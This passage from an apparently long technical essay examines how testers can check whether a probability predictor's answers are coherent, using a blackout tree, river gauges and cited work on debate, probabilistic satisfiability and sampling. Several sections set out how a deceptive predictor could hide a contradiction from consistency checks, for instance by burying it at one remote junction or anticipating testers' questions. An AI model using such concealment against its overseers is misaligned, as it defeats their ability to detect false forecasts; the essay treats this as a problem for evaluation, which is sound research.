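The predictor can move this gap to another part of the tree or divide it among many junctions. As long as it keeps the 1% at the top and the 5% at the bottom, the total stays at 4 points.

### One large gap or a million small ones

At one extreme, called concentrated incoherence, the predictor puts the whole gap at a single junction. Suppose one old transformer accounts for most of the danger. The route through it has a probability of about 4%, and the other routes share the remaining 1% equally. The predictor gives these probabilities for the individual routes, but for groups of routes it answers as if the transformer were no more dangerous than anything else. It gives 1% at the top, 0.5% for each half, 0.25% for each quarter, and so on down.

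All the junctions are now sound except the one directly above the transformer's route. There, the predictor gives the group a probability of about 1 in 52 million, although one of the two routes in it has a probability of 4%. Anyone who asked about that route would see the problem at once, because a single route can't be more probable than a blackout of any kind. But the answer for that route is only one of 2,097,151, and all the others are exactly those of a coherent predictor that spreads a 1% risk evenly over the routes.

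The predictor can bury the gap this deep only because the danger lies in one remote place. If the 5% were spread evenly over the routes, the honest probability of each half would be 2.5%, and no single junction below the top could hold a gap of 4 points. The predictor could still push the contradiction down, but only by splitting it among many junctions. Ten levels down, for example, it would have to make 1,024 junctions inconsistent, each by a factor of five.

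At the other extreme, the predictor divides the gap among all the junctions. This is spread incoherence. Suppose that the danger really is even, so each route has a probability of about 1 in 21 million. To get from 1% to 5% in twenty levels, the total has to grow at each level by the twentieth root of five:

5^(1/20) ≈ 1.084.

At the top, the predictor assigns a probability of 1% to a blackout and 0.542% to each half, for a total of 1.084%. At every junction below, the two halves also add up to about 8% more than the whole.

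| Level | Number of answers | Their total, concentrated | Their total, spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 1% | 1.08% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1% | 2.24% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 1% | 4.61% |
| 20 (the routes) | 1,048,576 | 5% | 5% |

An error of 8% is easy to mistake for ordinary noise. For small probabilities it equals about 0.08 in log-odds, the same as the average inconsistency of the most coherent model that Potash tested. But random errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so twenty of this size along one path from the top to the bottom would typically combine to a factor of about 1.4, up or down, while twenty in the same direction would combine to a factor of five.

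The gaps look even smaller in percentage points. The gap at the top is 0.084 points, and each gap just above the routes is less than a millionth of a point. A tester who accepts any difference below a tenth of a point would pass every junction in the tree.

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe something similar in their debates. If a conclusion is too sensitive to the probabilities of its subclaims, the estimator can lie completely about the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. For example, suppose a true conclusion needs all 1,000 of its subclaims to be true, and they are. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each subclaim 99.9%. These probabilities are consistent, because exactly one subclaim could be false, with each equally likely to be the one. If the estimator is honest from there on, the opponent can find a mismatch of only 0.1 percentage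 points under any one subclaim. The estimator spreads the lie across claims at the same level, whereas the blackout predictor also spreads it across levels.

### Why a sound junction doesn't show where to look

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could find Alice's mistake in four steps because he could count the primes in each half. A tester would like to search the blackout tree the same way, starting at the top and following whichever branch contains the gap.

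The tester asks about the top and its two halves. In the concentrated case, the answers are 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, and the junction is sound. Write G for the hidden gap under any point in the tree, meaning the sum of the routes below it minus the answer given there. At a sound junction,

G(whole) = G(left half) + G(right half).

Even a tester who already knew that the total gap was 4 points would learn only that the gaps in the two halves add up to 4. They could be 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2, and the three answers fit all of these equally well. To find out which is right, the tester would have to add up the answers for the 524,288 routes in one half, which is the kind of work a shortcut is meant to avoid.

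If the tester had no reason to suspect one side before checking the junction, the check doesn't provide one. Only one junction out of more than a million has passed, and the broken one is still as likely to be on the left as on the right. The same is true one level down. A tester who guesses at every junction will reach the broken one about once in 524,288 attempts.

Barnes and Christiano saw this in the arguments they wrote about physics puzzles. At every early branch point, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they knew of no easier way to find it than looking over every claim.

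The tester learns a little more in the spread case, because the top junction is already off by 8%. But both branches are off by the same amount, so following either one only leads to more junctions like the first.

### How a predictor differs from a debater

A dishonest debater can wait to see which claim the opponent attacks and then invent support for that claim alone. A predictor without memory lacks this advantage because it can't adapt its answers to what the tester has already asked. In effect, all 2,097,151 answers are fixed before the test begins.

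In the spread case, one short formula produces every answer, so the predictor doesn't have to store two million of them. At level d, the answer is 1% × 1.084^d ÷ 2^d.

The dishonest debater also decides how to split each claim, and the opponent can only choose among the pieces. A tester can ask the predictor anything, so instead of following the engineers' tree, they might ask about blackouts by month, by district or by the age of the failed equipment. These splits must all give the same total, so a predictor that hides a gap in one tree must also avoid a visible gap in many others.

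A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the theory of debate, made a similar point about debaters. An obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with ranges of numbers that might contain a prime factor, but the commenter suspected that it is often hard elsewhere and that most lies would lead to a contradiction fairly quickly. The post reports no experiment that tests this intuition.

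In other ways the tester is worse off than an honest debater, who has about the same abilities as the opponent. When a reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving about a case where the prover could locate a flaw and the estimator couldn't, Irving replied that the two should be the same or similar models. Against a much stronger prover, the estimator would face arguments it couldn't defend against. People who test a predictor may well have less information about the subject than the predictor has.

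The largest difference may be that a predictor can contradict itself without any strategy, whereas a dishonest debater is trying to win. According to Bengio and colleagues, even a well-trained predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution. Harmful errors could come from a goal-seeking process that training accidentally produced inside the predictor, but they could also be ordinary approximation errors.

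The rules of probability don't account for limited computing power, so they require a coherent predictor to be certain of the 87,653rd digit of π even if it hasn't had time to work it out. An honest predictor might assign a blackout a 1% probability because blackouts are rare, without having added up the probabilities of the routes to one. The tester would find the same 4-point gap and couldn't tell from the gap alone whether the predictor was dishonest or just hadn't done the sum.

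### Does the predictor need to know where its contradiction is?

A predictor may be unable to locate its own contradictions, just as a dishonest debater may not know where their argument fails. Suppose a predictor bases its answers to broad questions on a general estimate that blackouts are rare, and its answers to narrow questions on details such as the age of a transformer. Its answers will conflict where it switches from the general estimate to the details, and nothing inside the predictor has to record where that happens. Scientist AI could have a version of this problem. It can answer a question directly, or it can average over possible explanations generated by another component, the Explainer. Until training brings the two methods into agreement, they may give different probabilities for the same event.

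Even a predictor that was trying to deceive wouldn't need to locate its contradiction exactly. It would need to predict fairly well which questions people would ask, and keep its answers to them consistent. The contradiction could then be anywhere else.

A tester might hope to get help from an honest assistant with the same abilities as the predictor. If the assistant can read the predictor's internal workings, it might find the broken junction there, provided they record its location. Otherwise, the assistant has to search for the junction like everyone else.

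In the worst case, examining the predictor's code wouldn't help either. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a program that outputs 1 for every input, and another that outputs 0 for a single hidden input and 1 for the rest. If someone scrambles both programs using a technique from cryptography called indistinguishability obfuscation, nobody with limited computing power can tell them apart. The predictor with the dangerous transformer resembles the second program, since only one of its answers gives it away. But the proof concerns programs scrambled on purpose, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary training does this to a neural network.

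### Three predictors, one of which a coherence test can catch

The table compares an honest predictor with two dishonest ones in the version with the old transformer, where the honest probability of a blackout is 5%. One dishonest predictor has changed every answer required for consistency, and the other has left a contradiction at the bottom of the tree.

| | Honest | Dishonest but coherent | Dishonest, with a remote contradiction |
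|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at the top | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Sum of the routes | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Distorted answers | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Broken junctions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A tester who checked every junction would catch only the predictor with the remote contradiction. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, compares consistency checks to how detectives look for inconsistencies in a suspect's story. It warns that deceptions can often be consistent, and that training an AI system against such checks could accidentally make it a more consistent liar. In the table, such training would only have to move a predictor from the last column to the one beside it.

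The two dishonest predictors differ by only one answer. The danger lies on a single route, so a dishonest predictor needs to change only the answers on the path from the top to that route. To remove the contradiction, it also has to distort the answer about the transformer itself.

If the danger is spread evenly, consistency takes much more distortion. The predictor has already distorted its answers at all 1,048,575 junctions, but not its answers for the routes. To become consistent without changing its 1%, it would have to make its answers for the routes add up to 1% as well. If it kept the risk even, it would have to distort another 1,048,576 answers.

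In the transformer example, a predictor is therefore unlikely to leave the contradiction in place unless the last answer, about the transformer, is unusually hard to distort. It could be if the training data included inspection reports showing that the transformer is likely to fail, but no report stating the risk for the whole city. A false total would then be harder to detect than a false answer about the transformer. If the predictor distorted that answer too, no coherence test could catch it, but an engineer who had read the inspection reports might.

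## Why can a tester not simply check that all the answers fit together?

A tester who had all 2,097,151 answers in the blackout tree could check them with about a million additions, because a contradiction there always breaks the sum rule at some junction. For other sets of questions, working out whether the answers are coherent can take far too long even when the tester has all of them, and answers that pass every small check can still contradict each other as a whole.

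### What does the tester have to decide?

Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives the example of a doctor who hypothesizes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes. Studies show that each gene is present in 60% of patients. Can the hypothesis and the studies both be right?

The hypothesis and the three percentages can't all be true. If the hypothesis is true, each of 100 patients has at least two of the three genes, which makes at least 200 in total, but the studies give only 3 × 60 = 180. Any two of the percentages are consistent with the hypothesis. Given only the first two, for example, 20 patients could have both genes, 40 only the first and 40 only the second. The hypothesis then requires the last 80 patients to have the third gene, which conflicts with the studies only when the third figure, 60%, is included.

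This example has a shortcut, but another method works for any set of statements. The tester lists every possible world, meaning every combination of true and false for the basic statements. Three genes give eight worlds. The tester then looks for a probability for each world, with none negative and all adding up to 1. For every statement, the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true must add up to the probability that the predictor gave it. If such numbers exist, the answers are coherent. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether they exist probabilistic satisfiability.

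The list of worlds doubles with every basic statement. Twenty statements give about a million worlds, which a computer can handle, but a hundred give about 10^30.

### Why is this so hard?

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a method for any of them that is fast in every case.

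Coherence has a short proof, even though the list of worlds is very long. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that if m answers are coherent, the tester can always match them by assigning probabilities to at most m + 1 worlds. Someone can therefore prove that 100 answers are coherent by writing down at most 101 worlds and their probabilities, but finding those worlds is hard.

Even in the special case where the predictor gives every statement a probability of 1, the tester has to decide whether all the statements can be true together, which is a famously hard (NP-complete) problem in logic. That problem becomes easy when each statement mentions at most two basic ones, but the version with probabilities stays hard even then. Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove this using a puzzle about colouring a network with three colours, which we can restate as a problem about exams.

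A school has to fit its exams into three sessions: morning, afternoon and evening. The predictor gives each exam a probability of 1/3 of being in each session. It gives a probability of 0 to any exam being in two sessions, and to two exams with a student in common being in the same session.

- If a timetable without clashes exists, the answers are coherent. Take that timetable and make two more by moving every morning exam to the afternoon, every afternoon exam to the evening and every evening exam to the morning, and then doing it again. Give each timetable a probability of 1/3, and every answer comes out right.
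- If no such timetable exists, every possible world breaks one of the rules that the predictor is certain of, so the answers are incoherent.

The tester therefore can't tell whether the predictor is coherent without finding out whether the school's timetable is possible. The answers look equally reasonable whether or not the timetable is possible.

A tester looking for contradictions has a further problem, because short proofs are guaranteed only for coherent sets of answers. Someone could prove incoherence by presenting a set of bets that loses money in every world, but a checker would have to be sure that no world is an exception. Computer scientists expect that some incoherent sets of answers have no short proof of incoherence. An assistant who somehow knew that a predictor had given such a set would be like an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, aware of an error but with no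 short way to prove it.

### What the hardness result leaves open

NP-completeness is about the worst case, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary questions about floods or blackouts are as hard as a difficult timetable. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a fast method for sets in which each statement mentions at most two basic statements and the connections never form a circle. They also reported promising early results with a more general method, which Finger describes in a modern form. The computer starts with a few worlds and keeps adding one that brings the totals closer to the predictor's answers, until they match or no remaining world helps. This method always reaches the right result, but in principle the number of steps could double with each extra answer.

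A predictor can be coherent without much computation, so the theorem doesn't show that coherence is hard to achieve. For example, a predictor could store a thousand detailed scenarios and answer each question with the share of them in which the statement is true. Its answers would be quick to compute and would never contradict each other, however many questions anyone asked, though they might be badly wrong. This is a counterexample to the argument in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) that any limited agent, human or machine, can be coherent only up to a point because full coherence is so hard to check.

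Being both coherent and accurate is harder than being coherent alone. A predictor that was certain of everything would need only one scenario to keep its answers consistent. Dragonevskiy found something close to this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, which showed almost no measurable incoherence but was almost certain about most items.

### A loop of 101 river gauges

A tester can also miss a contradiction that takes no more than addition to check, because every small part of it is fine. Suppose that 101 gauges stand along a river. For a certain day next year, the predictor gives these probabilities:

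- 50% that the water at any particular gauge is above its usual level
- 0.1% that two neighbouring gauges differ, with one high and the other low
- 50% that the first and last gauges differ

Each answer sounds sensible. Neighbouring gauges nearly always agree, and the two ends are so far apart that they might as well be unrelated.

Now imagine 1,000 such days. There are 100 pairs of neighbours, and each pair differs on one day, so there are at most 100 days on which any neighbours differ. On the other 900 days or more, all the gauges agree, including the first and the last. The two ends can therefore differ on at most 100 days in 1,000:

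P(ends differ) ≤ 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The predictor's answer is 0.5, which is 40 percentage points too high.

Suppose that the tester has all these answers except the one about the two ends. What remains is coherent. We can toss a coin to decide whether the first gauge is high, then let each gauge copy the one before it, with a 0.1% chance of doing the opposite. This produces every remaining answer exactly. (The two ends then differ about 9% of the time.)

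The same thing happens if the missing answer is about two neighbours, say gauges 40 and 41. We can toss one coin for gauge 41 and copy the result along the river to gauge 101, then toss another for gauge 1 and copy that result along to gauge 40. Gauges 1 and 101 now depend on different coins, so they differ half the time, which matches the predictor's answer. All the other answers come out right too. Gauges 40 and 41 also differ half the time, but this contradicts none of the answers because nobody has asked about that pair.

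A tester can have every answer about individual gauges and 100 of the 101 answers about pairs and still find no inconsistency, because the answers conflict only when the whole loop is checked. In the blackout tree, three well-chosen questions were enough to expose a broken junction. A new question that cuts across the loop might help here, but the tester would have to suspect that there was a loop.

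Unlike river gauges, statements may not come in an obvious order. If each statement is closely linked to 10 others, a tester who starts from one of them can follow 10 chains of one step, 100 of two steps, and 10^12 of twelve. For each chain, the tester has to ask a question that compares the statements at its two ends. If the twelve-step chains all end at different statements, checking them at 1,000 questions a second will take about 32 years.

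That figure overstates the work when the chains reuse the same statements. Ten thousand statements with 10 links each have only 50,000 links in total, and a tester could ask about them all. A computer could then treat the probability that two statements differ as the distance between them, and find the shortest route from one to another. If the predictor's direct answer for two statements is larger than the length of the shortest route between them, the answers are incoherent. This method finds any contradiction like the one in the gauges without listing a trillion chains. Long loops are therefore a problem mainly for a tester who can't collect all the answers.

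### When does local agreement guarantee coherence?

Several fields have examples of things that fit together locally but not globally. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) gives some from databases, quantum physics and art, including Escher's picture of a staircase that seems to climb forever but returns to its start. The mathematician Vorob'ev worked out in 1962 exactly when this can happen with probabilities.

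Suppose a tester sorts questions into groups that may overlap. For each group, the predictor gives a probability for every combination of answers. Two groups agree if their probabilities match on the questions they share. By Vorob'ev's theorem, agreement between every two groups guarantees that a single distribution over all the answers fits every group, whatever the probabilities are, if and only if the groups are acyclic.

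To find out whether groups are acyclic, repeat two steps for as long as possible:

1. Delete any question that belongs to only one group.
2. Delete any group that lies entirely inside another.

If nothing is left except one empty group, the groups are acyclic.

We can try this on the gauges by treating each pair of neighbours as a group, and the two ends as one more. Every gauge belongs to two groups and no group lies inside another, so there is nothing we can delete. The loop is therefore cyclic, and agreement between groups doesn't guarantee that all the answers fit together. If we leave out one pair, a gauge at the break belongs to only one group. We delete it, and the rest of its group now lies inside the next one. We delete that too, and carry on until the whole chain has gone. This is why the answers became coherent whichever pair the tester left out. The same steps delete the whole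 blackout tree, so if all its junctions are sound, the whole tree is coherent.

A cyclic set of groups can still have coherent answers. *All noncontextuality inequalities for the n-cycle scenario* (Araújo, Quintino and colleagues, 2012), a study of quantum measurements that physicists can make only two at a time, gives the exact conditions for a single loop of yes-or-no statements. To apply them to the gauges, we choose any odd number of links in the loop. We add up the probabilities that the gauges at each end of those links differ, then subtract the same probabilities for all the other links. For the answers to be coherent, the result must never be larger than the number of chosen links minus one. If we choose only the link between the two ends, the result is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is above the limit of 0, so the answers are not coherent.

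Most real subjects contain many loops because statements tend to be related in more than one way, so a tester can seldom rely on Vorob'ev's guarantee. For example, a flood makes a bridge closure more likely, both make a late delivery more likely, and heavy rain affects all three.

### What if the tester checks every small group?

The tester could go beyond pairs and check every group of three statements, then every group of four, and so on. Mathematicians call these increasingly strict tests the Sherali–Adams hierarchy. *Sparsest Cut on Bounded Treewidth Graphs* (2013) gives the standard result that a set of answers passes at level r exactly when every group of up to r variables has its own distribution and these distributions agree wherever the groups overlap.

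A contradiction can go undetected at the first few levels. For example, a coach is going to divide some players into two teams, and the predictor assigns a probability of 2/3 to any two players being on opposite teams.

| Players in the group | Most even split | Pairs on opposite teams | Largest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| 5 | 3 and 2 | 6 of 10 | 60% |

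The answer of 2/3 is coherent for any three or four players, since the coach might always split them as evenly as possible, but it is too high for five. Even with a thousand players, a tester who checked only groups of four would find nothing wrong. Checking a single group of five would reveal the contradiction.

The groups sometimes have to be much larger. In *Sherali–Adams Strikes Back*, O'Donnell and Schramm (2018) restate a theorem by Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev that we can also describe with teams. Suppose each of n players has the same large number of randomly chosen rivals. Almost always, no division into two teams separates many more than half of the rival pairs. A coherent predictor therefore can't give rivals an average probability much above 50% of being on opposite teams. But an incoherent one could give them an average of 99% and still pass the test on every group of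 up to about n^c players, where c is a small positive number that depends on how many rivals each player has. This limit grows with n, so no fixed group size is always enough.

A different kind of test easily catches the same predictor. O'Donnell and Schramm point out that a quick calculation on the whole network of rivals, using a quantity called an eigenvalue, proves that the average can't be far above 50%. So when small checks fail, another practical check may still work. But the tester has to know the whole network and recognise which calculation to do.

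Checking even small groups of statements for consistency takes a lot of work when there are many statements. Dragonevskiy notes that for any fixed group size, the work grows only as a power of the number of statements, which computer scientists usually consider manageable. But a thousand statements contain about 166 million groups of three and about 8 trillion groups of five.

Dragonevskiy also predicted that a model trained to be coherent on small groups would not become coherent on larger ones. In one experiment, training against contradictions between a statement and its negation did carry over to a more complex pattern not covered in training. But half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a training term that rewarded accuracy fixed this.

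### How large is a contradiction?

Real predictors are slightly incoherent almost everywhere, so a tester who finds a contradiction also needs to know how large it is. The gauges show how much that size depends on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Size of the contradiction in the gauges |
|---|---|
| Smallest repair that changes only one answer | 40 percentage points |
| Smallest repair that shares the change among all 101 pairs | 0.4 percentage points each |
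| The same repair on the log-odds scale | about 1.0 each |
| Sure profit, as a share of what the trader puts up | 67% |
| Sure loss, as a share of what the other side puts up | 0.4% |

The second row is the measure that Andrews and Sarkar used for language models. The contradiction would disappear if the predictor raised its answer for every pair of neighbours from 0.1% to about 0.5% and lowered its answer for the two ends to 49.6%. A change of 0.4 points looks like rounding, but a tester who lets each answer be off by that much has to pass the whole loop, even though it contains a contradiction of 40 points. In a longer loop, the same tolerance would allow an even larger contradiction.

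Going from 0.1% to 0.5% is a large change on the log-odds scale. The smallest repair on this scale moves neighbours to about 0.27% and the ends to about 27%, which changes every answer by roughly 1.0. This is more than ten times the average inconsistency of the most coherent model that Potash tested.

The last two rows use the betting measures proposed in *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998). A trader buys 100 tickets, one for each pair of neighbours, that each pay $1 if the pair differs. At the predictor's prices they cost 10 cents in total. The trader also sells, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the two ends differ. If the ends differ, at least one pair of neighbours does too, and the ticket on that pair covers the payment, so the trader is certain to make at least 40 cents. In the worst case, the trader could lose 10 cents on the tickets bought and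 50 cents on the one sold. The trader's investment is therefore 60 cents, and the rate of profit is 40/60, or 67%. The person on the other side has to put up $100.40, mostly to cover the 100 tickets, so the rate of loss is 0.40/100.40, or 0.4%.

These two rates can also differ on which of two predictors is worse. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) gives an example in which exactly one of three things will happen. One predictor gives them probabilities of 60%, 70% and 20%, and another gives 50% to each. Both sets add up to 150% and have a rate of loss of 1/3, but the rate of profit is 3/7 for the first set and 1/3 for the second. With the first set, a trader can ignore the third outcome and make a sure profit from the other two, which add up to 130%.

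De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, show that sure losses match the size of the smallest repair for other measures too, not just for Andrews and Sarkar's. They also prove that no measure can have three properties that all sound reasonable:

- It is zero only when the answers are coherent.
- It changes smoothly as the answers change.
- It ignores any answer that plays no part in a smallest possible contradiction.

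A tester also has to decide how to count several contradictions. One measure is the best sure profit a trader can make per dollar of tickets. Suppose a predictor gives 60% to a flood and 50% to no flood. A trader can make a sure 10 cents by selling it a $1 ticket on each outcome, which is 5 cents per dollar. If the predictor makes the same mistake about a thousand unrelated events, the best rate is still 5 cents per dollar, because this measure reflects only the worst contradiction. An average over all the rules counts every contradiction, but it can hide a single one. In the blackout tree with the old transformer, a gap of 4 points averaged over more than a million junctions comes to about four millionths of a point.

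The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argues, in an abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *Measuring a person's incoherence* (2015), that there is no absolute measure of incoherence and that the right one depends on its purpose. The average gap across rules is a poor measure for finding a hidden contradiction that is concentrated in one place, and the largest gap at any single rule is a poor measure for finding one that is spread over many.

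*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to how people might use a predictor over time. It compares the predictor's current answer with the average of the answers it expects to give after learning something new. For a yes-or-no question, if the two differ by D, a trader can take up to D/(1 + D) of the other side's money for certain. Suppose the predictor now gives a 10% chance that the bridge will close, but its answers after learning whether the river floods would average 34%. Then D is 0.24, and the trader can be certain of taking about 19% of the other side's money.

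Reason and colleagues stress that a good result holds only for the question, evidence and new information that the tester chose. A predictor that gives coherent answers about the bridge and the flood can still give incoherent answers about the same bridge and a lorry strike.

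## Do random or chosen questions find more contradictions?

Random questions work well when contradictions are common. When contradictions are rare, chosen questions find more, but only if the tester has some idea where to look. Both methods can miss a single contradiction in an unexpected place.

### How many random checks are enough?

Suppose that a fraction p of all possible checks would fail, and a tester picks k of them at random. Each check passes with probability 1 − p, so

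P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, k has to be about 3/p.

| Share of checks that fail | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

In the blackout tree with the old transformer, one of the 1,048,575 junctions is broken, and 10,000 random checks have about a 0.95% chance of finding it. If the danger is instead spread evenly and the predictor pushes the contradiction ten levels down, 1,024 junctions are broken. The same 10,000 checks would then find about ten of them on average, and the chance of missing them all is less than 1 in 10,000.

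By the same formula, a tester who runs k random checks without a failure can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/k of all possible checks would fail. After 10,000 checks, that limit is 0.03%, which still allows about 300 broken junctions in a million. The limit holds even for a predictor designed to deceive, as long as it can't predict which checks the tester will pick.

A million junctions may not be too many to check. Potash paid about $4 to put 1,590 questions to GPT-6.1 Sol. At that price, asking all 2,097,151 questions in the blackout tree would cost about $5,200, and the tester wouldn't need to sample. But each two-way question the engineers add doubles the cost. If they used forty instead of twenty, the cost would be about $5.5 billion.

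### How many checks reveal a small bias?

When the predictor spreads the contradiction over the whole tree, the two halves of every junction add up to about 8% more than the whole. A single junction isn't enough to show this, because an honest predictor's answers are noisy too. Suppose an honest predictor typically misses by 10%, in either direction. Its average over n junctions then typically misses by 10%/√n, the standard error. With 14 junctions the standard error is about 2.7%, so a bias of 8% is three standard errors from zero. An honest predictor's average would be that far above zero only about once in 740 tests.

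Noise can also hide the bias. A tester who checks 14 junctions and requires the average to exceed three standard errors will detect the biased predictor only half the time, since noise lowers the average as often as it raises it. Checking 34 junctions raises the chance to about 95% and takes 102 of the more than two million questions in the tree.

The calculation depends on some assumptions:

- The noise at different junctions is independent. If the predictor overestimates everything to do with winter, for example, errors at many junctions move together and averaging removes less of them.
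- The tester knows how an honest predictor behaves. Here, its errors average out to zero.
- The bias has the same sign at every junction.

The second assumption is doubtful for real models. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They gave it 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, and asked about each label separately. The three probabilities should add up to 1, but Jev's added up to 1.14 on average. This is a larger error of the same kind as the blackout predictor's, yet nothing suggests that Jev was hiding anything. People's probabilities also tend to add up to more than 100% when they judge three or more possibilities that cover every case.

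Potash's experiment gives realistic figures for the noise. Some questions appeared in three wordings, so Potash could separate inconsistency that changed with the wording from inconsistency that persisted. The last column of the table uses these figures in the calculation above to show how many junctions the same 8% bias (0.08 in log-odds) would need to reach three standard errors.

| Model | Noise from rewording | Lasting variation between questions | Average lean | Junctions needed |
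|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.26 | +0.08 | 220 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.26 | −0.11 | 450 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 | +0.14 | 720 |

These numbers are still small, but they apply only if the tester knows each model's usual lean. A negative lean means the direct answer is lower than the one recalculated from its parts, as with the blackout predictor. A tester who expected no lean would therefore suspect Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a model like Claude Haiku 5.5 had the blackout predictor's bias, its own lean would more than cancel that bias. Potash's questions differed from those in the blackout tree, so the figures are only a rough guide.

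Alternating the sign of the predictor's errors wouldn't hide the bias, because the gaps in the tree must still total 4 percentage points. Confining the bias to the top ten levels could hide it. The halves there would have to exceed the whole by about 17%, but those levels contain only 1,023 junctions. A random sample of 10,000 junctions would include about ten of them, too few to move the average noticeably.

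### Where should a tester look first?

A tester who starts at the top would notice that bias at once. Neighbouring junctions share answers, so checking all 1,023 junctions in the top ten levels takes only 2,047 questions. This check covers the broad questions people are most likely to ask, and it can't miss a large gap in those levels.

It misses everything further down, so if the predictor breaks the 1,024 junctions on the next level, every check passes. A predictor trained against this test could easily end up with its contradictions there, where 10,000 random checks would almost certainly find them. A tester should therefore run both tests. When the danger is even, a predictor that puts its whole gap on one level has almost no chance of passing both, whichever level it uses. Both tests still miss the transformer's junction.

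To find the transformer, a tester could ask more questions about junctions where a mistake would do more harm. The predictor's answers won't reveal which junctions these are, but engineers might list 10,000 that involve old equipment. Suppose the tester makes 10,000 checks, half drawn from this list and half from the whole tree. If the broken junction is on the list, the chance of finding it rises from 0.95% to about 40%, but if it isn't, the chance falls to 0.48%.

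Software engineers have long argued about whether this kind of grouping is worthwhile. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared random tests of a program with tests drawn from separate groups of inputs, and found that the grouping added little. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional Sampling Strategy*, review a proof that, under certain conditions, the only way to be sure of beating random testing wherever the failures are is to take tests from each group in proportion to its size. The gain can be negligible. In the blackout tree, 5,000 checks in each half still find a single broken junction about 0.95% of the time. Sampling by stakes gives up this guarantee but has a much better chance of finding the broken junction when the list is right.

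The tester can still estimate how many junctions are broken overall by giving less weight to failures from the list. In this example, each counts about a fiftieth as much as other failures, because the tester was about fifty times as likely to pick it. This method is called importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses it to draw more of the inputs that are likely to produce a rare output.

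Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. They could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have by repeatedly sampling the original model.

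They also showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 attempts at each request, the model had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

Repeating a question reveals rare answers, but a hidden contradiction may come from answers that never change, in which case the tester needs to find rare questions instead. To copy Angell and colleagues' method, a coherence tester would need an altered predictor that contradicted itself in the same places as the original, but more often, and it isn't clear how to make one.

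### Can one failure lead to another?

A tester who doesn't know where to look might still learn from the failures that turn up. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared this approach with random testing on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. The program rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a position with no pawns and no castling doesn't affect either side's chances, so the rating should stay the same.

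For the random test, they generated positions at random, applied seven turns and reflections to each, and recorded the largest change in the rating. For the guided test, they ran a genetic algorithm three times, which makes new positions out of the most inconsistent ones it has found so far.

| Change in rating | Random positions | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
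| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The guided search found fewer small inconsistencies than the random test, but many more large ones. One guided run found a change of more than 1, which is half the scale, and the random test found none that large.

Access to a model's internals can also guide the search. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that reads the facts of a legal case and predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. When they reworded a fact chosen at random, the prediction flipped only if it had been close to 50%. When they instead reworded the fact that the model's final layer had weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped.

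The chess search works because small inconsistencies lead it to larger ones. About one random position in seven has a change of more than 0.05, so the algorithm always has something to improve on. In the blackout tree with the transformer, a guided search has no small failures to follow, so it does no better than chance. In the spread version, gaps are everywhere, but the tester doesn't need a search because averaging a few dozen junctions is enough.

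### What does a failed search prove?

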